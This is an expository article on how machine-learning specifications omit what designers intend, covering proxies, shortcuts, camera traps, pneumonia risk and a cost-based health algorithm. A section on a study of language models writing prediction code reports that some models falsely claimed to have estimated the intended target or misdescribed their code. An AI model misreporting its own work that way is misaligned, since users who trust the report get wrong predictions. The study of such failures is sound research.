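# Narrow problem specification in machine learning and what it leaves out

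## What it means to specify a problem for a learning system

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs in which people supply examples of a job done correctly, and an automatic procedure searches for a rule that reproduces them. People write the specification rather than the rule. The specification includes the quantity to predict, the examples to learn from, the score that counts as success, any instructions in words, and the conditions under which the program should work. The procedure solves the stated problem, which is the one the specification literally sets out. The people who wrote the specification usually had a fuller problem in mind, the intended problem, and many failures of learned systems come from the difference between the two. Choosing a small enough task sometimes avoids this difference, but not always.

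### Learning from examples

A program can learn to read handwritten digits from a collection of examples called the training set. Each example has an input, here a small greyscale picture, and a target, the digit the picture shows. A model is a formula that uses many adjustable numbers to turn an input into a guess at the target. The loss is a penalty on each guess, in the simplest version 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training means adjusting the numbers until the average loss over the training set is as low as the procedure can get it.

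A model could get a perfect training score by memorising the examples, so developers keep some back and score the finished model on those, which is called a held-out test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the test's central role in the field to the late 1980s. After years of unmet promises, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began to judge the work it funded by scores on unseen data. On MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, current methods classify about 99.87% of the held-out pictures correctly.

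In *Lecture slides for textbook Machine Learning*, Tom Mitchell (1997) said that a program learns if its performance at a task T, by a performance measure P, improves with experience E. For a program that plays checkers, T is playing the game, P might be the share of games it wins, and E the games it has played. Enni and Assent (2021) treat this definition as canonical in *Learning by Design*, and point out that somebody has to design and quantify all three before learning can start, and that the resulting task is typically under-specified.

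The quantity a developer would really like to make small is the expected loss:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the model, X is an input, Y is its true target, and E is the average over all the cases the data source could produce. R(f) is the average loss for the model's guess f(X) on new cases drawn at random from that source. With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the long-run error rate. Nobody can compute R(f), because nobody has all the cases, but the average loss over n held-out test examples gives an estimate. For example, a digit reader that gets 13 of 10,000 test pictures wrong has an estimated R of 0.0013.

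According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is sound if the test examples played no part in building the model, are drawn independently from one fixed source, and are numerous enough. The score is then good evidence only about that source. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that accuracy figures fail to carry over even between similar datasets, though model rankings held up surprisingly well in the years when image recognition dominated the field.

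### Narrow is one thing, complete is another

A narrow task has few kinds of input, output and setting, while a complete specification covers everything the designers care about. People often confuse the two, but a narrow task can still be incompletely specified. Reading digits is about as narrow as tasks get, yet the usual specification doesn't cover what the program should do with a letter O, a smudge, or a barred seven from a country whose writers are not in the collection.

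*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured how much worse a classifier performs on a narrow task when the pictures come from new locations. The task was to sort camera-trap pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest into 15 classes of animal. Camera traps are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained on 13,553 images from ten of the locations got 19% of the pictures wrong on other days at those same locations. At nine new locations, in the same region and with a similar mix of animals, it got 41% wrong. Cropping each picture tightly around the animal, which requires a person or another program to find the animal first, cut the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error rate at the new locations was still more than twice as high. The background therefore explains part of the difference but probably not all of it, since lighting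 and camera type also change between sites.

This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model is trained on and those it is used on. The designers wanted a program that recognises coyotes, but they specified one that recognises them in front of ten particular cameras.

### Where a consideration can go missing

Omissions do the most damage in the choice of target, because every later step depends on it. Often nobody has recorded what the designers want to know, so they choose a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives graduation as an example of a proxy for academic success, and hospital readmission as one for quality of care. A readmission count misses patients who fared badly at home and never came back. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025)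 interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they choose targets, and found them making do with whatever records they had. The data scientists weighed five criteria, including validity and how well a model could predict the target, and some switched targets when the first proved too hard to predict.

Language models now make some of these choices, and not very well. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for cases where past decisions had already altered the recorded outcomes. For example, children whose cases were investigated may have received services that changed what happened to them, but a screening worker needs to know the risk if nobody intervenes. Without a hint, none of the six models in the August 2026 round wrote code for the right target in the child-welfare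 and health-care settings. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of responses for an employment setting. More than half of the newer models' child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in prose but didn't address it in the code. Success rose to 99–100% when the prompt stated the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, but only a user who already knows these can write such a prompt.

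The training examples can omit whole kinds of cases or contain a regularity unrelated to the task. A model may learn a shortcut from such a regularity. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" to mean a rule that works on the training examples and on held-out examples from the same source, but fails elsewhere because it relies on something other than the intended features.

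The score can give equal weight to mistakes that differ in seriousness. A Columbia University lecture gives the example of a spam filter, where a stray advertisement in the inbox is a mild annoyance but an important email in the spam folder is a disaster, and suggests weighting the first mistake 1 and the second 10. If filter A lets through 50 spam messages and blocks no real mail, while filter B lets through 20 and blocks 20 real messages, B makes fewer errors (40 to 50) but has a worse weighted score (220 to 50).

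A specification can omit the conditions of use, as with the camera traps, and instructions given in words also omit requirements. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, one of which was giving travel advice that should mention visas and bad weather. They then gave language models from 2024 and early 2025 prompts that stated only some of the requirements. The models reliably met 41.1% of the omitted ones. They were good at guessing formatting requirements but poor at guessing conditional ones, such as those that apply only to some trips. When prompts stated more of the requirements, performance fell by as much as 19%.

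The next eight cases take these places roughly in order. The first two concern the target, and the next five cover the examples, the score, the conditions of use, instructions and formal statements. The last returns to the examples through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

### Cows, camels and grass

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration of a shortcut, an imagined model that has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert. The model learns to classify landscapes instead of animals, so it fails on cows at the beach. The score reflects little of this, as some invented numbers illustrate.

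Suppose there are 1,000 training photos: 500 of cows, all on grass, and 500 of camels, all on sand. A shape rule classifies each photo by the animal's outline, while a background rule labels green backgrounds "cow" and beige ones "camel". Both rules get all 1,000 photos right. They also get all 200 held-out photos from the same source right, because every cow there stands on grass too, and more photos from that source would not distinguish them. This is called underspecification: different models score equally well on the held-out test. On 100 photos of cows standing on sand, however, the shape rule gets all 100 right and the background rule gets none.

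The obvious repair is to add exceptions by replacing 20 of the 1,000 training photos with ten of cows on sand and ten of camels on grass. A rule that labels animals by their background still gets 980 photos right, and a developer who sees a score of 98% has little reason to worry. A flawless rule based on the animal's shape would score 100%, so in principle training now favours it by two points. But learned shape rules make mistakes, for example when an animal is far away or half hidden by a bush. If the shape rule gets 30 of the 1,000 photos wrong, it scores 97%, which is lower than the background rule. In general, if a share p of the photos breaks the background pattern and the shape rule errs on a share q, the background rule scores higher whenever p is smaller than q. In a place where half the animals stand on the "wrong" ground, the background rule's score drops to 50%, while the shape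 rule's stays near 97%.

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes an artificial test problem in which the background matches the animal 95 to 99% of the time and the animal's own signal is a hundred times fainter than the background's. Beery and colleagues tested a commercial image-labelling service on real photographs. It returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for a cow in an Alpine pasture, but for a cow on a beach its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and not "cow".

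Arjovsky and colleagues partly blamed the custom of shuffling all the data together before splitting off a test set. If cows stand on pasture in 80% of the photos from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference is a clue that pasture is not part of being a cow, and shuffling removes that clue. They proposed keeping the sources separate and searching for a representation of the picture on which the same classifier is best for every source. This requires data sorted by source, and the 2021 test problems showed that a method of this kind that works from training error may still accept rules that use the background.

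Models trained on a large part of the internet can still be fooled by misleading cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 such cues, including an umbrella on a sunny day and ski poles carried by somebody walking, and tested 15 image-and-text models from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's o3 answered 50% of the questions correctly on synthetic pictures containing the cues, compared with 85% on ordinary ones. The researchers had picked cues that fooled at least one of three other models, so the gap is weak evidence of how often such cues occur in practice. Further training on varied examples of misleading cues raised one small model's accuracy from about 35% to 78% on kinds of cue it had not trained on, but lowered its overall performance by about 14%. Those models are old now, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language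 Models* (2026) still describes backgrounds that lead models to report objects that aren't in the picture.

### The rowboat

An older form of this difficulty arose when researchers tried to give programs common sense by writing facts as sentences of logic. In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, John McCarthy called it the qualification problem. A full statement of the conditions under which an action succeeds seems to need an implausible number of qualifications. Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other, and however many conditions are added, anyone can think of another. McCarthy imagined posing a river-crossing puzzle to a man who suggests walking to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one, and who then objects to the official solution because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy thought that writing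 "no bridge, no leaks" into the puzzle would be cheating, because people manage without it. He wanted a formal rule for jumping to the conclusion that the only obstacles to the crossing are those that follow from the known facts, and he granted that outside a puzzle this conclusion is only a conjecture.

Learning from data seemed to avoid the need to list every condition a solution depends on. Geirhos and colleagues write that for complex problems, people mostly cannot formalise the intended solution, so they estimate it from examples. Nobody has to write down that oars must fit their rowlocks if the records of ten thousand crossings include some where they didn't, because the failed crossings raise the loss of any model that ignores the fit. This works only to the extent that the records vary. Suppose all ten thousand boats came from a hire company that checked the oars every morning. A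 model trained on those crossings can learn a great deal about wind, current and load, and its held-out score may be excellent, but for a boat with no oars it will return the same forecast as if the oars were there. Another ten thousand crossings from the same company would not fix this. Somebody still has to think of the oars, and then either collect some crossings without them or avoid using the model for such boats.

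## Pneumonia risk: treatment missing from the prediction target

Doctors treat the patients they worry about most, so hospital records contain those patients' outcomes with treatment but not without it. In the mid-1990s, a pneumonia project in the United States encountered this problem while choosing a model for a clinical trial.

The project aimed to predict each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Home treatment costs less and is safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what the team built and why it set aside its most accurate model.

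That model was a neural network, a formula with hundreds of adjustable weights. On one dataset it reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each feature a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

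The team chose logistic regression anyway because another program, which produced readable if-then rules, had learned a rule that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues explain that the pattern in the records was real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without it, they would have been at much higher risk. A hospital that used the rule to choose patients for home treatment would have sent asthmatics home without that care.

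The team knew several ways to patch the network, such as deleting the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics. But they couldn't interpret the network, so they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care and so appeared to be at low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing one weight from negative to positive.

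The performance lost through this caution depended on the data. On a second dataset, of 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on those patients. Each model labelled a chosen share of patients, between 10% and 60%, as survivors, and the error rates of all eight were within one percentage point of each other.

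Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) thought carefully about how to score their models in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. They wanted about 99% of the patients labelled "low risk" to survive. When a death among the "low risk" patients counted the same as a needless "high risk" label, the rule learner classified about 90% of test patients correctly by calling nearly everybody low risk. When such a death counted 30 times as much, the rules called only 35% of patients low risk, and 99% of those survived. Overall accuracy fell to 45%, which the team was willing to accept.

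None of this weighting helped with asthma, because it counted only deaths in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that because the records covered only inpatients, any model built from them assumes that low-risk inpatients would do no worse at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma.

### An additive model with an asthma term

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542, or 10.86%, had died. Each record had 46 features, from age and blood pressure to chest X-ray findings. They trained a generalized additive model, which predicts the probability of death p from a sum:

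log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + pair terms

The left side is the log-odds, a rescaling of the probability that lets the features' contributions be added together. On the right, b is a baseline, and each f is a curve learned from the data that gives one feature's contribution. Ten more terms cover pairs of features, such as age and cancer. A 10% risk corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2. The age curve runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to +0.35 for those over 85, so with everything else average, the predicted risk is about 8% for the younger patient and about 14% for the older one. Anyone can plot the curves and read them one at a time. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much less readable.

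The asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s. An expert can delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term is centred to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall. If the asthma term were −0.3 (an invented value), an otherwise average asthmatic would get a predicted risk of 7.6%. Setting the term to zero would raise the risk to 10%, and setting it to +1.1 would raise it to 25%. The expert can make the edit in seconds but can't use the records to choose the value.

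Deleting the asthma term may also leave some of the pattern behind. Another feature counts a patient's diseases, including asthma, and another records wheezing. If the researchers removed the asthma feature and retrained the model, the terms for those features could take on part of its misleading reduction in predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues warn in general that adding or removing a feature changes the curves of related ones.

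They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care, and they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

The doctors' decisions affected the features as well as the outcomes. For most measurements and findings, the hospital database recorded 0 both when a value was normal and when nobody had written one down, and Cooper and colleagues note that there was no way to tell these apart. Most patients have a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and the model gives them a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors don't usually order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, the model's predictions depend partly on doctors' first impressions, and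 a hospital that began testing everyone and recording the results would disrupt those predictions. Heart rate is 0 for 91% of patients, and nobody has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model's risk curve has no data behind it in the range where most people's heart rates fall.

### The risk in the records and the risk at home

Let X be a patient's features, let T be 1 if the patient received treatment and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. Let Y(1) be the patient's outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. Each patient's records contain only one of these two outcomes.

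A model trained on the recorded outcomes estimates E[Y|X], the average outcome among patients with features X under whatever care they received. A doctor deciding whether a patient can safely stay at home needs E[Y(0)|X], the average outcome if none of those patients were treated. The recorded average is a mixture:

E[Y|X] = P(T=1|X) · E[Y|X, T=1] + P(T=0|X) · E[Y|X, T=0]

The more often doctors treated a given kind of patient, the more the mixture of outcomes reflects treatment. This is decision dependency, meaning that past decisions have altered the outcomes in the data.

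A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom have asthma. It sends all the asthmatics to intensive care, where 6% of them die; 25% would die at home. Of the other 900 patients, 11% die, whether they are treated in hospital or at home. A model that learns the hospital's records perfectly gives asthmatics a 6% risk of death and everyone else 11%. If the hospital then sends home the 100 patients with the lowest predicted risk, it sends home the asthmatics, and 25 of them die instead of 6.

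A held-out test wouldn't reveal this problem. On the hospital's own records, the ranking that puts asthmatics at lowest risk has an AUC of 0.52, while the ranking a doctor needs, with asthmatics at highest risk, has an AUC of 0.48, worse than guessing.

Under some conditions the right number is recoverable. Zhang and Coston set out the standard ones. The recorded outcome has to be the one that belongs to the treatment the patient actually received, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Among patients with the same recorded features, treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared without it, which statisticians call conditional ignorability. And some patients of every relevant kind must have gone untreated, which they call overlap. Then

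E[Y(0)|X] = E[Y|X, T=0]

and a model trained only on untreated patients estimates the right quantity. Suppose the imaginary hospital had kept 20 of its 100 asthmatics at home, chosen by lot, and 5 of them had died. The untreated death rate is 5 in 20, or 25%, as it should be. Weighting leads to the same place: each untreated asthmatic stands for five, so 5 deaths count as 25 in 100.

If doctors chose the 20 themselves, they probably kept the mildest cases at home, perhaps going by how a patient looked, which no database records. Perhaps only 2 of them would have died, and the same formula would give 10%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives a decision-maker's unrecorded judgement as an example of how this assumption fails, and notes that such assumptions sometimes can't be tested.

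When the hospital treats every asthmatic, overlap fails, and no method can estimate their untreated risk from the records alone. A second hospital could have identical records, with 100 asthmatics in intensive care and 6 deaths, but, unlike at the first, only 3% of its asthmatics would die at home. Any analysis of the records would give the same answer for both hospitals, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. A model trained only on untreated patients would still output a risk for an asthmatic, but it would be extrapolating from people without asthma.

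Overlap was worse in the real dataset than in the imaginary hospital. All 14,199 patients were inpatients, so if "treatment" means admission, overlap failed for every one of them. Data on outcomes without admission had to come from elsewhere, and Ambrosino and colleagues planned to check their model on a separate study that included outpatients. A randomised experiment would supply the data directly, but Caruana and colleagues note that withholding care from patients to get cleaner data is usually unethical.

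Current methods for "prediction under intervention" build the treatment into the model, so that a doctor can get the predicted risk with or without it. To do this, they need an estimate of the treatment's effect. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), which deals with blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, takes causal estimates as an input and lists the method's dependence on their quality as a limitation.

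### Harm that leaves the accuracy intact

Checking a model's accuracy after doctors start to use it can fail to catch a bad model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a proof and an example.

In the paper's example, a cancer centre has given radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with a good forecast, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it helped and treats those who benefit little.

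An invented example shows how the AUC can rise while outcomes get worse. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. In the slow group, 60 survive with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without. When the fast group receives radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. When a policy based on the model's forecasts withholds it from them, 20 more patients die and the AUC rises to 0.71, because the survival gap between the groups has widened.

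Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUC cannot fall if a treatment helps every group and doctors reserve it for patients with a good forecast. The proof assumes a yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the change harms the patients who no longer get the treatment, yet the AUC doesn't fall. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Real hospitals are much more complex, and their past treatment varied from patient to patient, so the proof doesn't show how common such cases are. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical but realistic case. A model predicts poor survival for patients who have had stem-cell transplants, so doctors don't offer them ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Their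 survival gets worse, and if the machines improve, nobody finds out that these patients could now benefit.

Calibration is a different check, which tests, for example, whether 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. The model in the radiotherapy example would fail it, because only 20% of the fast-tumour group now survive. But the model would also fail if it had led doctors to save people. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that stays calibrated after deployment has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

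Monitoring would have revealed the asthma error sooner. If the imaginary hospital sent its asthmatics home, they would die more often than forecast and the AUC would drop from 0.52 to 0.44, but there would be 19 extra deaths in the first thousand patients. A falling AUC does not prove harm, however, since it also falls when doctors give extra care to patients flagged as high-risk and the care works. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) therefore does not assume that a predicted risk equals a patient's risk once the model influences treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares their patients' outcomes. Such a trial is far slower and more expensive than computing an AUC.

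### Language models and the choice of target

Without a hint, the language models in Zhang and Coston's study mostly failed to handle this same problem, decision dependency. The study tested six older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The child-welfare task was to predict whether someone would report a child to a hotline again within six months, and the intervention was an investigation with family services. The health-care task was to predict a patient's costs (a doubtful stand-in for medical need), and the intervention was a care programme. The employment task was to predict later earnings, and the intervention was job training. In each task, the intended target was the outcome without the intervention.

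Every prompt contained a description of the data, ten sample rows and a request for code. The seven versions of the prompt differed only in the hint at the end. Each model answered each version 30 times per dataset, for a total of 9,240 answers. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers without running the code. It agreed with a human grader on whether the code had the right target in 104 of 105 checked answers from newer models. The table gives the percentage of answers whose code had the right target.

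| Hint in the prompt | Older: child welfare | Older: employment | Older: health care | Newer: child welfare | Newer: employment | Newer: health care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 0 | 23 | 78 | 2 |
| How the predictions will be used, and that the intervention may change outcomes | 51 | 51 | 57 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| The same, with the target named briefly | 56 | 79 | 67 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
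| The same, with the target spelled out | 68 | 78 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Target in mathematical notation, with the ignorability assumption | 93 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Procedure only: train on untreated cases | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Target, assumption and procedure | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A few sentences in ordinary language were enough for the newer models, so a user has to notice the problem but doesn't need to know the statistics. The good results on employment without a hint may partly reflect familiarity with the data, which are well known in the causal inference literature.

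Answers that described the problem in prose but ignored it in the code were most common in child welfare. Without a hint, they made up 57% of the newer models' answers there, against 40% in health care and 14% in employment. Of GPT-6 Astra's 30 child-welfare answers, 28 explained the problem and none dealt with it in the code. It's debatable how bad this is. The prompt asked for a model of the recorded outcome "to inform future screening decisions", so the code solved the stated problem but not the intended one. In 63 of the 86 child-welfare answers of this kind, the text warned that the predictions were not risks without intervention. A user who reads the warning can ask again, but one who only runs the code gets predictions of the wrong target. When given one of the three plain-language hints, the older models falsely claimed to have estimated the intended target, or misdescribed their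 code, in 8.1% of answers, which is worse than not mentioning the problem.

Leaving treatment out of the prediction target affects predictions more in some settings than in others. In the artificial child-welfare records, the average risk of another report is 30% without an investigation and 10% with one. About half the cases were investigated, so a model trained on all of them would predict an average risk of about 20%. In the health-care data, only about 0.9% of patients were in the care programme, so excluding them from the training set would change most predictions very little.

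Code that predicts the right quantity can still get it wrong if its assumptions fail, and the models seldom mentioned those assumptions. When the prompt merely told them to train on untreated cases, the older models named an assumption in 2.4% of the answers that did so, and the newer ones in 21.1%. On the pneumonia records, following that instruction would leave no patients to train on, which anyone would notice. But if a hospital treated all its asthmatics and only some of its other patients, the code would run and output a risk for asthmatics without having trained on any.

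### Whether readable models are enough

Caruana and colleagues make a good case that readable models help. Somebody found the asthma rule because it was readable, and in their re-analysis readability did not reduce accuracy. But someone still has to recognise that a pattern is wrong. The 1990s researchers had readable models and were looking for problems, yet they missed the patterns involving chest pain and lung disease. Models also become harder to read as they grow. The rule learner's models had between 90 and 427 rules each. A second model of the same additive type, for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers illustrated it with three patients and the top six terms for each.

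In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned roughly half a dozen things that are true of the data but wrong for the intended use. Caruana wants clinicians involved from the start to find them, but concedes that many users of the finished model never want to look inside it, only to see a red, yellow or green light.

The asthma rule was also an easy error to spot because it had the wrong sign. Suppose that 40% of pneumonia patients with heart failure would die at home, that hospital care cuts this to 15%, and that 11% of other patients die. The model's heart-failure term would be positive but much too small. A cardiologist checking the curves would see nothing odd, because doctors expect a positive term.

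## Health-care costs used as a stand-in for medical need

The pneumonia records showed whether each patient died, which was the outcome doctors cared about. Nobody records how much medical care a person needs, so a developer who wants to predict need has to predict a stand-in, such as the health-care costs that one widely used American algorithm predicted.

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated health problems dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Both are expensive, so the organisers have to choose whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helps them choose. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers seldom see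 how such products work, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, along with the patients' later health records.

The algorithm's input was a year of insurance claims for each patient, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. Its developers left out race and trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Health systems used the prediction as a measure of need.

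A programme with limited places would ideally take the people it can help most. Health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest needs, and the developers assumed that those people would cost the most. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the assumption about costs.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The sample came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. It included 6,079 primary-care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit from the programme.

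At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements matter because the number of diagnoses a patient has depends partly on how often they see a doctor.

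The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation behind the 46.5% figure used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm knows a year ahead. It also replaced White patients only with Black patients, never with sick White patients below the cut-off. The figure is therefore not a forecast of what a repaired algorithm would do. When the team trained new models to predict illness instead of cost, the groups those models selected were less than 30% Black.

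### Why the algorithm looked sound

The algorithm worked well at predicting health-care costs, the target its developers had chosen. Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs in the following year. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

Health-care costs didn't reflect illness equally for Black and White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when the researchers matched them on the specific conditions. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, even with insurance,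 and some Black patients distrust the health system or face prejudice in it. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

An accurate cost model can misjudge need. Suppose, for illustration, that each chronic illness leads to $10,000 of spending in group A but only $7,500 in group B, because patients in group B get less care. A perfect cost model gives the same score, $30,000, to a patient in group A with three illnesses and a patient in group B with four. In general, if spending in a group is k dollars per illness, a score of r dollars corresponds to r/k illnesses, and more accurate cost predictions don't change this.

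A held-out test can't reveal the problem either, because the held-out examples also use costs as their target. Passi and Barocas (2019) make the general point in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that when training and test data are mislabelled in the same way, the test measures how well a model predicts the label rather than the true outcome.

*A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) describes a model that predicts costs far more accurately than the standard formula for Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. The standard formula put 10.1% of Black members and 12.2% of Hispanic members in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs. The new model put 15.8% and 22.9% there, close to the true figures of 16.0% and 23.1%. This makes it better for forecasting spending. But if some of those members cost little because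 they have trouble getting care, a programme that used the new model to find people in need would be more likely to miss them than one that used the standard formula.

The original finding extends beyond one hospital. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019) looked at the tenth of patients with the highest spending in a nationally representative survey and found that the Black patients were in worse health than the White patients.

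### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their target. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
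|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients, though the group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending. A care programme can't prevent most spending, but it can hope to prevent emergencies and hospital stays. The model trained on total costs was worse at predicting these than the model trained on them directly, so total cost was a doubtful target even for a programme meant only to save money.

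The doctors who reviewed the referrals corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its national data from 3,695,943 patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The result shows how the scores would change but does not show whether any patient got healthier.

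### The case for costs, and the trouble with diagnoses

Developers can have good reasons to predict costs. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer called cost a very efficient summary of a person's health needs and said that many datasets include it and it requires no cleaning. An insurer planning next year's budget needs to predict cost itself. Avalere Health's *CMS HCC Risk Adjustment Model 2019* explains that Medicare pays private plans according to what it expects each member to cost. A formula designed to mispredict costs would underpay some plans and overpay others.

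Even in Medicare risk adjustment, some researchers argue for a target other than past spending. If a group has received too little care, a formula fitted to its past spending will keep payments to health plans too low for the group to be treated properly. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) tests two ways of adjusting payments for minority groups to match "fair spending targets" instead. Better prediction won't settle this dispute, because it is about what the government should pay for.

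A count of chronic conditions misses undiagnosed illness, such as diabetes in someone who never sees a doctor. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that recorded diagnoses reflect clinicians' judgement and resources, and that proxies may capture access to care more than disease. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap at equal scores was larger than 26.3%, and a model trained on diagnoses would keep part of the bias. Blood tests depend less on judgement, but results exist only for patients whose clinicians ordered the tests.

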